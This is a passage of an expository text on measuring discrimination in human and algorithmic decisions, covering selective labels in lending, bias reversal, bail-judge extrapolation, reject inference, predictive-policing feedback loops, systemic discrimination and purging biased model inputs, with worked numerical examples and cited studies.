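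The correction raised the estimated share of uses of force against Black and Hispanic people that were discriminatory from about 10% to 39%. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2026) later reported in *Corrigendum* that a coding error had set ρ to 0.35 instead of 0.32 for Black people in one table, but the effect on the results was slight. The size of the correction depends heavily on ρ, so it is less certain than the direction.

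### The dispute over later decisions

Knox and colleagues suggested that their criticism applied well beyond police use of force. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* that researchers can still measure discrimination in a later decision even if an earlier one was biased. Their example is a prosecutor who reads a police report and decides whether to charge the person arrested. They ask whether the prosecutor would have decided differently if the same report had described a person of another race.

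To answer this from records, researchers need a condition that Gaebler and colleagues call subset ignorability. Among arrested people with the same information on file, race must be unrelated both to the decision the prosecutor would make if told the person was Black and to the decision the prosecutor would make if told the person was white. The condition can hold even if the arrests were unfair, but it fails if, for example, prosecutors also read witness statements that the researchers lack, and those statements are more common in white people's cases.

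The two sides partly measure different things. Of the 6 extra uses of force in the example above, 4 happened in serious incidents and 2 in minor stops that would not have happened to white people. Knox and colleagues want to count all 6. Gaebler and colleagues would compare similar stops, so if the records show how serious each incident was, they would find the gap of 24% against 20%. For the minor stops, the records contain no white people to compare with.

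They also disagree about how often the records are good enough. Knox and colleagues think that an officer's suspicion or sense of threat affects both the stop and the use of force, and that written reports seldom capture it. This objection is strong when one officer makes both decisions in the street, but weaker when a second person decides from a written file that researchers can also read. At the bank, an investigator could test the decisions of a head-office underwriter who saw only the paperwork much more easily than those of a loan officer who met the applicants, discouraged some of them from applying and then ruled on the rest.

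More data on the first step would help both sides. Knox and colleagues show that, given their other assumptions, counts of everyone the police encountered, by race and circumstances, would be enough to estimate the overall effect of race on the use of force. For traffic stops, they suggest sampling passing cars from roadside cameras and matching the number plates to police records. New York now has data on less serious encounters under the How Many Stops Act. According to the Thurgood Marshall Institute's *Analyzing the first year of NYC police encounter data*, officers classed 98% of encounters as the lowest level, and were significantly more likely to approach Black people than white people at every level. These records still leave out people officers saw but did not approach. The bank's nearest equivalent would be a branch's old appointment diaries, which might list people who came in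 to ask about a loan but never applied.

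## Correcting for outcomes that were never observed

An old appointment diary might show who asked about a loan and never applied, but nothing in the bank's archive shows whether those people, or the applicants the officers refused, would have repaid. This problem, known as selective labels, affects both training and testing a model.

How much missing repayment outcomes distort a lending model depends on what the loan officers knew. If officers decided only on facts in the file, approved and refused applicants with the same file would be equally likely to repay. A model could then learn from the approved applicants, provided there were some for each kind of file. The problem is harder if officers also used facts that nobody recorded. Suppose 100 applicants have the same file, and 50 of them also brought an employer's letter that was never recorded. People with a letter repay 90% of the time,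 the others 50%, and officers lend only to those with a letter. A model trained on the results will predict 90% for every future applicant with this kind of file, although the true rate is 70%. Testing the model on the bank's own borrowers won't reveal the error, because 90% of the borrowers with this kind of file did repay.

In *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues simulated a lender that repeatedly retrained its model on the applicants it had accepted. The model's bad-loan rate appeared to be 1.4% when measured on accepted applicants, but when the model was used to select from a representative set of new applicants, 21% of the resulting loans went bad.

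The researchers also had data on 1,967 small loans in Spain that a real lender, Monedo, had approved at random. Of these, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo approved normally. Selection cannot explain the whole difference. Monedo's main files contain 39,579 accepted and 18,047 rejected applicants, so even if every loan to a rejected applicant had gone bad, the rate for the whole pool would be only 58%. The random sample probably came from a riskier pool, perhaps at a different time.

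### When biased selection reverses the bias

Selective labels can also lead a model to favour the group that past decision-makers disliked. Suppose 100 men and 100 women with identical CVs apply to the warehouse company. In each group, 20 people give an excellent interview, and 90% of them would do well in the job. Another 30 give a good interview, and 70% of them would do well. The other 50 give a weak interview, and 40% of them would do well. Overall, 59% of each group would do well. Managers hire men whose interviews were excellent or good, but only women whose interviews were excellent. Nobody records how well each person interviewed.

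| What the model learns to predict | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Doing well, among people hired | 39 of 50 (78%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Being hired, among all applicants | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Being hired and doing well, with blanks counted as failures | 39 of 100 (39%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

A model trained on the performance of the people who were hired gives women higher scores, because the managers hired only exceptional women. The other two models reproduce the managers' prejudice.

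Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, call the pattern in the top row bias reversal and prove that it holds generally under certain conditions. Let X be what the files record, U what only the manager sees, and Y the person's later performance. The manager hires a man if E(Y | X, U, A) is at least c, and a woman only if it is at least c + τ. As the prejudice τ grows, the women who still get hired have better and better values of U. The average that a model learns for hired women,

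E(Y | X, A = women, hired),

therefore rises or stays the same, while the men's average does not change. In police searches the bias works through a lower bar. Officers who search Black pedestrians on weak suspicion find contraband less often, so a model trained on those searches rates Black pedestrians as lower risks.

Reversal occurs only if decision-makers use information missing from the files and the outcome is free of label bias. If the managers also gave poor ratings to 4 of the 18 women who did well, the women's score in the top row would fall to 70%, below the men's. The model's inputs must also include each person's group or allow it to be inferred. Otherwise, more prejudice in the old decisions can move the gap between the groups' scores in either direction.

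Rambachan and Roth illustrated the theory with New York police records containing over 350,000 searches. To simulate prejudice, they treated some searches as if they had never happened, set a lower bar for searching Black pedestrians, and hid the officers' stated reasons from the models. As the simulated prejudice increased, a model predicting contraband put fewer Black people in the riskier half, while a model predicting the decision to search put more of them there. The simulation confirms that the mechanism works on realistic data, but it doesn't show how often real decisions meet the theory's conditions, since the researchers built the prejudice to fit them.

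A reversed bias is still an error. The model in the top row overrates men by 19 points and women by 31, so a company relying on it would find that the women it hired fell short more often than it expected. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) finds that where past discrimination was severe enough, a firm does better on average over time with a model that inherits the bias than with one that reverses it. An auditor could also misread the history, because a model that favours women may have learned from managers who held women to a higher standard.

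### Learning from lenient judges

Courts that allocate cases by rota offer a way to estimate the missing outcomes. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, studied judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. Their reference qualification is misconduct potential, meaning whether a defendant would miss a court date or get arrested again if released. Nobody observes this for defendants in jail, but the method needs only each group's average:

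1. Check that the judges receive comparable defendants, which is the point of quasi-random assignment.
2. For each judge and group, calculate the release rate and the misconduct rate among those released.
3. Plot misconduct against release and extend the line to a release rate of 100%. A judge who released everyone would see everyone's outcome, so the line's height there estimates the group's average risk.
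4. Use that risk to calculate what share of the defendants who would behave, and of those who would not, the judges released.
5. Compare these shares between groups.

In a hypothetical example, three judges release 60%, 80% and 90% of the defendants in one group, and 12%, 16% and 18% of those released commit misconduct. The misconduct rate rises by 2 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the release rate, so extending the trend to a 100% release rate gives an estimated misconduct rate of 20%. If all 1,000 defendants in a group like this were released, about 200 would commit misconduct and 800 would not. The same procedure gives an estimate of 25% for a second group.

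| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk | 20% | 25% |
| Judges released | 800 of 1,000 | 700 of 1,000 |
| Misconduct among people released | 128 (16%) | 140 (20%) |
| Release rate for those who would behave | 672 of 800 (84%) | 560 of 750 (74.7%) |
| Release rate for those who would not | 128 of 200 (64%) | 140 of 250 (56%) |

In symbols, D = 1 now means release and Y = 1 means that the person would commit misconduct if released. With m(a) for the misconduct rate among released members of group a, and μ(a) for the whole group's risk,

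P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = a) × (1 − m(a)) / (1 − μ(a)),

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = a) × m(a) / μ(a).

Group 1's release rate is 9.3 points higher among people who would behave and 8 points higher among those who would not. Arnold and colleagues average the two gaps, weighting each by how common that kind of defendant is. The overall risk is 22.5%, so the result is 0.775 × 9.3 + 0.225 × 8, or about 9.0 points. The raw gap in release rates is 10 points, so by this measure nine-tenths of it is discrimination and the rest reflects the groups' different risks. Infra-marginality does not distort the result, because the method compares release rates among people with the same potential outcome.

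### Judges and an algorithm in New York

Arnold and colleagues applied the method to 595,186 cases that 268 New York City judges heard between 2008 and 2013. The judges released 73% of defendants. After adjustment for the court and the time of the hearing, white defendants were released 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. The extrapolated average risk of misconduct was 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants. Among defendants with equal misconduct potential, the gap in release rates was 4.2 points, or 62% of the original, which is the researchers' most conservative estimate. Other ways of fitting the extrapolation line gave a gap of 5.4 points, or 79%. The researchers also estimated that 87% of the judges favoured white defendants.

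This measure covers more than a judge's response to race. If heavier policing has given Black defendants longer criminal records than white defendants of equal risk, a judge who relies on those records adds to the gap. Adjusting for the charge and the criminal record, which are bad controls here, reduced the gap from 4.2 points to 3.5. The measure leaves out any earlier injustice that made people more likely to commit misconduct.

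A model trained on the same cases did no better. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) trained a model on released defendants to predict misconduct from the charge and criminal history, without race, ethnicity or gender. They set the cut-off so that the model would release 73% of defendants, as the judges had. At equal misconduct potential, the model recommended release for white defendants 7.9 points more often than for Black defendants, which accounted for 76% of the model's raw gap of 10.4 points. The working-paper version (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) reported 8 points and 77%. A simpler regression model had a gap of 6.7 points.

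Measuring a model this way takes one more extrapolation. For each group, the researchers needed the share of defendants whom the model would release and who would then commit misconduct. They calculated this share among the people each judge had released, then extended the trend across judges to a 100% release rate, which gave 22.6% for white defendants and 21.3% for Black defendants. Dividing these shares by each group's overall risk of misconduct shows that the model would release 65% of the white defendants who would commit misconduct, compared with 49% of the Black defendants who would.

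Most of the model's gap came from these defendants. Among people who would have behaved, the racial difference was too small to distinguish from chance. An auditor who compared only false positive rates (how often the model would detain people who would have behaved) could therefore have missed the discrimination.

Missing outcomes mattered little for this test. An estimate from released defendants alone was only 1.2 points lower, probably because the judges had released nearly three-quarters of all defendants. A bank that refuses most applicants has less reason to expect such a small error. Correcting for missing outcomes can also help when training a model. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, combined such a correction with a method for purging biased inputs, and report that the correction made the model's predictions more accurate.

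### Checking the rota and the line

New York assigns judges to courtrooms and shifts by a rotating calendar, and defendants appear soon after arrest before whichever judge is on duty. To check whether this made assignment effectively random, the researchers tested whether defendants' characteristics predicted their judge's leniency among cases from the same courtroom and shift. The p-values were 0.30 for white defendants and 0.10 for Black defendants. Neither is clear evidence of non-random assignment, although the result for Black defendants leaves some doubt.

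The bank could run the same check if its underwriters took files from a shared queue. If a manager sent difficult applications to experienced staff, the results of those staff would not be comparable with anyone else's. An underwriter must also affect repayment only through the lending decision. If lenient underwriters also gave borrowers lower interest rates, more of their borrowers would repay for that reason alone, and the line would give the wrong estimate.

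Extending the line requires a bigger assumption. In the invented case, the most lenient judge releases 900 of every 1,000 people in group 1, and 162 of them commit misconduct. The straight line implies that 38 of the other 100 would too, but no one has observed what they do when released. If extending the line gave a risk of 25% for group 2 when the true risk was 35%, correcting the error would reduce the estimated discrimination from 9.0 points to 5.0.

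In New York, the conclusion that discrimination existed is more certain than the estimate of its size. With white defendants' risk at 34.6%, Black defendants' risk would have to be 51.6% for the discrimination to disappear. That difference of 17 percentage points is nearly double the researchers' largest estimate.

They also tested the extrapolation on a quantity they could check. They predicted every defendant's misconduct from recorded facts, hid the predictions for people in jail, and extended the line as before. The resulting estimates came close to the true average prediction for both races, though the confidence interval narrowly missed the true figure for white defendants. The test is useful but limited, because judges may detain people for reasons missing from the file, which the predictions cannot reflect.

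Another check allowed judges' leniency to change over the years. The estimates stayed similar but became too imprecise to rule out zero discrimination.

Rearrest is an imperfect measure of misconduct too. Arnold and colleagues argue that if police rearrest Black offenders more readily, their method overstates Black defendants' risk and understates the discrimination. The police records that Fogliato and colleagues studied suggest that this assumption about police may not hold for robbery and assault. Arnold and colleagues' New York results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, which is more reassuring.

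### Bounds instead of a line

An investigator who distrusts the line can instead calculate bounds from the best and worst cases. If none of the 100 unreleased people in group 1 would commit misconduct, the group's risk is 16.2%, and if all of them would, it is 26.2%. The range is narrow because the judge released nearly everyone. For New York, the bounds on discrimination are 2 and 9 points when based on a release rate of 80%, and 4 and 7 points when based on a rate of 90%. This method doesn't require guessing the shape of the line, but it still requires comparable defendants.

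Researchers have used these methods to study child protection, where no one observes what would have happened at home to a child placed in foster care. *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 200,000 allegations of maltreatment. Calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. The gap was concentrated among children at risk at home, so it may partly reflect a failure to protect white children. *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) used bounds to extend the analysis to national data and again found higher placement rates for Black children.

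Bounds are much less useful when most outcomes are missing. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) describes a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 credit applicants, and 169 of those accepted defaulted. The default rate for the whole pool could be anywhere from 1.7%, if every rejected applicant would have repaid, to 61%, if none would have.

### Guessing what refused borrowers would have done

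A bank that applies one scorecard to every application has no lenient officers whose approvals could show how applicants refused by stricter officers would have repaid. Lenders have long tried to make up for these missing outcomes with reject inference, which assigns estimated outcomes to refused applicants and adds them to the training data. The simplest version uses the current model's predictions as the estimates, so it can repeat the model's mistakes and make them look better supported.

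Kozodoi and colleagues developed a more careful version that labels only selected refused applicants. In their main simulation, it recovered about a quarter of the performance lost to missing outcomes, and they conclude that reject inference has modest potential. The Heckman model, an older method from economics, estimates the lender's decision and the borrower's repayment together. It outperformed their method only when the lender had overridden more than 20% of the scorecard's decisions because of unrecorded facts.

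They had more success with testing. Their procedure randomly assigns each refused applicant a repayment outcome, using the probability from an existing score, and then measures the model's performance on all applicants. It repeats this many times and averages the results. In the simulation, the typical error in the estimated share of bad loans fell from 20 percentage points to 9. But the existing score may be biased against a group, so an investigator looking for discrimination should try several assumptions about refused applicants from each group.

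Repeated retraining can make missing outcomes worse. A bank that wrongly considers a group safe will lend to its members, see defaults and correct the mistake. If it wrongly considers a group risky, it won't lend to them and may never find out. Scarone (2026), in *Principled Bias Detection and Mitigation across the ML Data Lifecycle*, describes a simulation of ten rounds of lending, with a new model after each round. In one dataset, 22.0% of all applicants were defaulters. These were the shares of defaulters in the training data after ten rounds:

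| Treatment of refused applicants | Defaulters in the training data |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 17.1% |
| Use the model's own predictions as their outcomes | 26.8% |
| True share among all applicants | 22.0% |

A bank that chose its strategy by a standard measure such as accuracy alone could easily pick the wrong one. Using the model's own predictions produced the highest accuracy of the seven strategies in Scarone's simulation, even though it badly distorted the data. Using everyone's true outcomes was less accurate than leaving refused applicants out. *Balancing Performance and Inclusion* also reports a trade-off between ordinary accuracy and how well a method handles refused applicants. Two of the five guessing methods in Scarone's simulation kept the share of defaulters close to the truth, but a lender would struggle to know which methods to trust without some real outcomes for refused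 applicants.

### Approving a few applicants at random

The most direct way to get real outcomes is to lend to some of the people the model would refuse. Suppose a bank approves 6,000 of 10,000 applicants from one group, and 5,400 of them repay. It also lends to 200 of the other 4,000, chosen by lottery, and 120 of them, or 60%, repay. This suggests that about 2,400 of the 4,000 would probably have repaid. The bank's ordinary decisions therefore approved about 5,400 of the 7,800 applicants in the group who would repay, or 69%. Allowing for chance in the lottery, the figure lies between roughly 67% and 72%. The bank can repeat the calculation for another group and compare the two without extrapolating.

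In Scarone's simulation, approving 2% to 5% of refused applicants was enough to show how badly past decisions had distorted the data, with almost no loss of accuracy. But these approvals can be expensive. In the example above, 80 of the 200 extra borrowers default, so a bank would probably want to start with small loans. Default also harms the borrower, which is another reason to cap loan amounts and a reason to avoid harsh collection.

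*Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) raises legal and ethical objections to random decisions. Two people with identical files may get different answers, which could violate European non-discrimination law, and customers may consider a lottery unfair. Some random policies would also refuse people the bank expects to repay. A lottery that only adds approvals avoids this last problem, but unlucky applicants would still be refused a loan that someone similar received. The objections are stronger in criminal justice, where a court could hardly release dangerous defendants by lottery. The natural variation between judges is so valuable there for this reason.

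Lee and colleagues suggest giving applicants a better chance of approval when the model is less certain about them. These applicants often belong to groups that banks excluded in the past, so approving more of them would give the bank data it lacks. In the researchers' simulations, simple versions of this policy improved fairness measures without reducing the lender's returns. If applicants' chances differ, the bank must record them and weight the results accordingly. An approved applicant who had a 1 in 10 chance counts as ten people, and one who had a 1 in 50 chance counts as fifty.

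### Feedback loops in predictive policing

When a lender refuses a loan, no repayment record is created, but predictive policing can add to the data it relies on. These programs use past crime records to decide where to send officers, and the offences those officers discover can enter the records used for the next prediction.

Suppose two neighbourhoods, North and South, have the same amount of crime. Police records happen to start with 60 offences in North and 40 in South. Each week, a program sends 80 of the city's 100 patrols to the neighbourhood with more recorded crime and 20 to the other, and each patrol records one offence.

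| | Recorded in North | Recorded in South | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After 1 week | 140 | 60 | 70% |
| After 2 weeks | 220 | 80 | 73% |
| After 10 weeks | 860 | 240 | 78% |

The records appear to justify the program's continued patrols in North, but it would keep sending patrols there even if South were more dangerous. If each patrol in South found 1.5 offences instead of one, North would still have 72% of recorded crime after ten weeks.

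The size of the effect depends on how the police allocate patrols and where the records come from. If the program divided patrols in proportion to recorded crime, North's share would stay at 60%, so the original error would persist without growing. Residents' reports also weaken the feedback loop. If each neighbourhood produced 50 reports a week on top of what patrols discover, North's share would settle near 65%. Dividing discovered offences by the number of patrols would remove the apparent difference between the neighbourhoods here, since officers find one offence per patrol in both places. This correction works only if the police record where they patrolled.

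Evidence from real cities is mixed. In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran a published version of the PredPol algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. This was a simulation, however, and it used drug offences, which police mostly discover themselves.

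A later field experiment in Los Angeles found no such effect on arrests. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), officers followed either the algorithm's predictions or those of human crime analysts, chosen at random each day. The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. Brantingham and Mohler had helped found the company that sold the algorithm, but the random assignment makes the experiment better evidence of what the program added than a simulation is. It is much weaker evidence that the records were sound, because the analysts also worked from police data. A feedback loop that began before either method was used would affect arrests on both kinds of day.

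## Measuring discrimination built up over earlier decisions

A decision-maker who treats every file alike can still pass on discrimination, because earlier decisions affected what is in the file. Suppose the warehouse company's recruiters prefer applicants who have supervised people before, and earlier employers mostly promoted men. The recruiters could apply one rule to everyone and still invite more men. A correspondence study would not detect this discrimination, because its invented men and women have the same experience. A regression that adjusted for experience would also miss it. Experience is a bad control here because it was itself affected by the earlier discrimination.

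### Splitting the gap in two

Bohren and colleagues divide total discrimination, the whole gap between equally qualified people, into direct and systemic discrimination. Correspondence studies measure direct discrimination. Systemic discrimination is the gap that arises when discrimination in other decisions has changed what the current decision-maker sees.

In this invented example, the men and women were equally able when they started work, but earlier employers promoted more of the men.

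| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Have supervised before | 60% | 40% |
| Invited, among those with experience | 50% | 40% |
| Invited, among those without | 20% | 15% |
| Invited overall | 38% | 25% |

Total discrimination is 13 percentage points. If the women had as much experience as the men but recruiters still treated them as they do now, 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 15 = 30% of the women would get invitations. The 8 points between the men's 38% and this 30% are direct discrimination, and the 5 points between 30% and the women's actual 25% are systemic.

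In symbols, let r(a, s) be the rate at which recruiters invite members of group a whose file shows s, and p(s | a) the share of the group with such a file. Both describe people with the same reference qualification. Then

total = Σ p(s | men) × [r(men, s) − r(women, s)] + Σ r(women, s) × [p(s | men) − p(s | women)],

where the first sum is the direct part and the second is the systemic part.

The calculation can also be done in the other order. If the women kept their actual experience but recruiters treated them like men, recruiters would invite 32% of them. Direct discrimination would then account for 7 points of the gap and systemic discrimination for 6. Neither order is more correct, so Bohren and colleagues also give an average of the two, which here would be 7.5 points direct and 5.5 systemic.

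The systemic part of the discrimination depends on how much weight the later decision-maker gives to what the earlier one changed. The 20-point difference in experience would do no harm here if recruiters ignored experience, and more harm if they invited only people who had it. Adding up the direct discrimination at each stage therefore does not give the total.

### Worse records, missing records and lost skills

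Earlier discrimination can worsen the records on which people are later judged, as when heavier policing lengthens Black defendants' criminal records. A judge who knew the size of that bias could adjust for it.

Information that was never created is harder to allow for. Bohren and colleagues tested this in an online labour market where men and women performed equally well. First, 199 recruiters chose between pairs of workers after seeing each worker's gender and task score, and they hired men 28 percentage points more often. Then 501 hiring managers each considered one worker, but saw the worker's score only if a recruiter had hired that worker. These are the gaps in the managers' hiring rates, where positive numbers favour men.

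| | Stronger workers | Weaker workers |
|---|---|---|
| Total discrimination | 24 points | 3 points |
| Direct | 15 points | 7 points |
| Systemic | 9 points | −4 points |

Managers hired workers without a score less often than those with a good score, but more often than those with a bad one. The recruiters' bias therefore hurt strong women, who had no score to show. It may have helped weak women, although chance could explain the −4. Careful payers among the invented bank's recent immigrants are in a similar position to the strong women.

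Discrimination can also reduce people's actual skills, for instance when an employer trains only some of its staff. Even expecting discrimination can affect performance. In an experiment from the 2023 draft by Bohren and colleagues, two companies paid participants for their effort, but one paid one group less for the same effort. Members of that group who expected this worked less hard, so they also earned less from the other company, which treated everyone alike.

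### Iterated audits

To measure systemic discrimination by experiment, Bohren and colleagues propose the iterated audit, which covers at least two successive decisions. The constructive version measures each link separately:

1. Send employers matched applications without work experience, to measure discrimination in first jobs.
2. Estimate how much that discrimination reduces one group's chance of gaining experience.
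3. Send matched applications with and without experience, to measure how employers treat each kind of applicant from each group.
4. Combine the results as in the warehouse example.

This works when the earlier decision adds only something simple to the file, such as one line of experience. Recommendation letters can differ in thousands of ways, too many to test. In an experimental version for such cases, researchers collect or generate the documents that members of each group would receive. They attach these to otherwise identical applications, varying the name and the document separately. This measures the effect of the whole document but may not show which parts mattered.

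### Two rounds of hiring

Bohren and colleagues tried the constructive version on entry-level sales jobs at five national automotive companies, including AutoZone and O'Reilly. They chose this sector because Kline and colleagues had found the largest racial gaps there. Each job was meant to receive four applications, two with Black names and two with white names. One applicant of each race had worked at a nearby automotive business for between six months and two years, and the other had no work experience.

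| Callback rate | White names | Black names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 points |
| Experience | 31% | 27% | 4 points |

The researchers emphasise the gap among inexperienced applicants, where the callback rate was 13 points lower for Black applicants than for white applicants after adjustment for city. Experience raised callback rates by about 10 points on average, but by about 14 points for Black applicants and 5 for white applicants. Black applicants were therefore less likely to get a first job, even though the experience would have helped them more.

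Because a callback doesn't always lead to a job, the researchers asked 107 hiring managers in the industry how often one leads to an offer. Their answers averaged 55% for inexperienced applicants and 71% for experienced ones. The researchers also counted local openings at the same companies and found a median of 8 per town or city. With that many openings, systemic discrimination made up about half of total discrimination in the second round.

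The published averages allow a rough check. Suppose everyone applies for all eight jobs and employers decide independently. A white applicant's chance of at least one offer in the first round is

1 − (1 − 0.256 × 0.55)⁸ ≈ 70%,

and a Black applicant's is about 45%. After a second round of eight applications, about 82% of white applicants and 62% of Black applicants would have an offer in that round, a gap of 20 points. If experience helps everyone as much as it helps Black applicants, the shortage of experience explains 9 of the 20 points, which is close to half. If it helps everyone only as much as it helps white applicants, the shortage explains 4. If the researchers' own calculation was similar, "about half" is the higher of two defensible answers.

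In the same calculation, the 9 points also depend on the number of openings. They fall to about 1 where there is only one opening, because few people of either race gain experience, and to under 5 where there are eighteen, because most people of both races find a first job. Bohren and colleagues likewise conclude that action against discrimination in first jobs would reduce later gaps most in places with a moderate number of openings.

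The experiment was small, with about 250 applications of each kind. The 4-point gap for experienced applicants has a standard error of around 4 points, so chance could explain it. The evidence that experience narrows the gap is also fairly weak, significant only at the 10% level. All these figures come from the October 2024 draft. The abstract of the 2025 journal article by Bohren and colleagues gives no numbers, but it also describes heavier discrimination against inexperienced workers and high returns to experience.

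### Recommendation letters for men and women

The same draft applies the experimental version to recommendation letters. Earlier studies had found that referees describe similarly qualified men and women differently. To keep the qualifications identical, Bohren and colleagues had ChatGPT write letters for invented engineers and computer scientists from the same facts, changing only the name. The letters for men were more formal and more positive, and more often presented the candidate as someone who takes charge. One letter called a man "self-driven", while another called a woman "diligent".

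The researchers then made three sets of applications with equivalent résumés:

| Set | Name | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| A | Man's | Written for a man |
| B | Woman's | Written for a man, with the name and pronouns changed |
| C | Woman's | Written for a woman |

Comparing A with B measures direct discrimination by the employer, comparing B with C measures the effect of the letters, and comparing A with C measures the total. The researchers asked 296 hiring managers to rate four candidates each. The managers had a reason to answer carefully because the researchers used their ratings to find them real candidates.

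Managers offered the men in set A wages 21% higher than the women in set C, and were more likely to recommend the men for the next stage. Both gaps nearly disappeared when the letters were the same. Measured in standard deviations, the total gap in hiring ratings was 0.29, of which 0.27 was due to the letters. For wages, the total gap was 0.31 and the effect of the letters was 0.43. The letters' effect was larger than the total because managers offered women with men's letters slightly more than they offered men, though this difference was not significant. An ordinary correspondence study would have compared only sets A and B and found no discrimination.

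The researchers scored the letters for language about ability, leadership, independence and standing out, but adjusting for these scores left almost all of the gap between A and C. Counting gendered words would therefore not have revealed the cause either. A company that wants to know whether references disadvantage women should instead swap whole letters between candidates.

The experiment is better evidence that letters can have this effect than of how large the effect is in real hiring. The researchers had ChatGPT write the letters and checked that a first batch showed the expected bias before asking for more in the same style. They used only two men's and two women's first names.

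### Whether later decision-makers make up for it

The 2023 draft suggests that recruiters seldom give more credit to people whom earlier employers held back, even when they know those employers discriminated. Hiring managers rated résumés with Black names about a fifth of a standard deviation lower when the work histories reflected the discrimination that an earlier study had measured. Nearly all of this gap came from the work histories, even though the researchers had told the managers how the difference arose.

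A second experiment made the bias easier to correct. The researchers assigned workers to groups at random, so neither group was better, and then biased the performance figures for or against each group. Participants who saw the biased figures, and knew about the bias, corrected for only part of it in their assessments. The next set of participants saw only those assessments and made no significant correction, although they too knew about the bias and would have earned more by correcting for it. Warning a company's recruiters about biased records is therefore unlikely to be enough to correct the bias.

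### Successive decisions in child protection

The Michigan study by Baron and colleagues, which found that Black children were 55% more likely to enter foster care than white children at the same risk, also measured how much each stage of the process contributed to that gap. A screener on the state's hotline first decides whether a call deserves an investigation. An investigator then visits the family and decides whether to remove the child. Because Michigan assigns screeners and investigators more or less at random, the researchers could estimate each group's risk by the method used for New York's judges.

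A child enters foster care only if both officials say so, and the gap divides accordingly:

overall gap = screeners' gap × placement rate for investigated Black children + investigators' gap × screening rate for white children.

Suppose screeners receive 1,000 calls about Black children and 1,000 about white children at the same risk. They refer 650 of the Black children and 600 of the white children to investigators, who remove 6% of the Black children and 4% of the white children from their homes. That makes 39 Black children and 24 white children, a difference of 15. How much of this difference is attributed to each group of decision-makers depends on the order of the calculation. Starting from the figures for white children and changing the removal rate first attributes 2% × 600 = 12 removals to the investigators and 50 × 6% = 3 to the screeners. Changing the number of referrals first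 attributes 50 × 4% = 2 to the screeners and 2% × 650 = 13 to the investigators.

In Michigan, screeners sent calls about Black children to investigators 5 percentage points more often than calls about white children at the same risk. Investigators then removed Black children 1.7 percentage points (50%) more often. Screeners accounted for 13% to 19% of the overall gap, a share that a study of investigators alone would have missed. Investigators widened the gap even though they could see nearly everything the screeners had seen and had up to a month to decide.

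Closing this gap by removing fewer Black children from their homes could do harm. The researchers estimate that this approach could widen the racial gap in adult convictions by 10%. Among children who would have faced further maltreatment at home, 8.5% of Black children and 4.5% of white children entered foster care, and earlier research in Michigan found that children at such risk did better in foster care. The study measures maltreatment by whether the agency investigated the family again within six months. This measure has the same weakness as rearrest in the New York study if neighbours and teachers report Black families more readily.

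Investigators also record each child's race, so this part of the records reflects their judgement too. In *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024) compared the investigators' entries with the race given in school records. About 11% of Black children and 9% of white children had a different race in the agency's files, often "multiracial" or "other". Using the agency's entries hid about 24% of the discrimination in placements.

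### Following the gap through a model's inputs

A model can pass on earlier discrimination much as a recruiter does. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, an investigator can calculate each input's share exactly. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, compare people with the same true outcome. Let Γₖ be the average gap between groups in input k among such people, and βₖ the weight that the model gives the input. The gap in scores is then

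Δ = Σₖ Γₖ × βₖ.

This invented example uses a model that predicts pretrial misconduct. Each gap is the average for Black defendants minus the average for white defendants who are equally likely to commit misconduct.

| Input | Gap (Γ) | Weight (β) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior convictions | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.012 |
| Missed court dates | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| Total | | | 0.022 |

Black defendants' risk scores are 2.2 percentage points higher than those of equally risky white defendants. The gap in missed court dates is half as large as the gap in convictions, but it contributes almost as much to this difference because the model gives missed court dates more weight. An input with a gap in the opposite direction would offset some of the difference.

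To find the gaps, the researchers regress each input on race and the true outcome Y:

Xₖ = constant + Γₖ × G + ψₖ × Y + error,

where G is 1 for Black defendants and 0 for white defendants. Nobody knows Y for defendants in jail, so the researchers estimated the averages they needed by extrapolating from lenient judges.

They then purge the inputs by subtracting Γₖ from every Black defendant's value and train a new model on the results. In the example, a Black defendant's three convictions would become 2.6. Any linear model trained on purged inputs has an average gap of zero at equal true outcomes. Subtracting the whole average difference between the groups would generally not achieve this, because some of it may reflect real differences in risk.

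In New York, Arnold and colleagues used 12 inputs on criminal history and current charges. Nearly all raised Black defendants' scores relative to those of equally risky white defendants. An ordinary model's scores were 2.5 percentage points, or 8%, higher for Black defendants at equal misconduct potential. Purging removed this gap, and the final model's average squared error was 12.1% lower than the ordinary model's.

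The gain in accuracy came from correcting for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants, which on its own reduced the squared error by about 12.5% but barely changed the racial gap. Purging then removed the gap but lost a little of the accuracy. Purging also worked fairly well when the researchers ignored the jailed defendants, which is useful for organisations without anything like a court rota.

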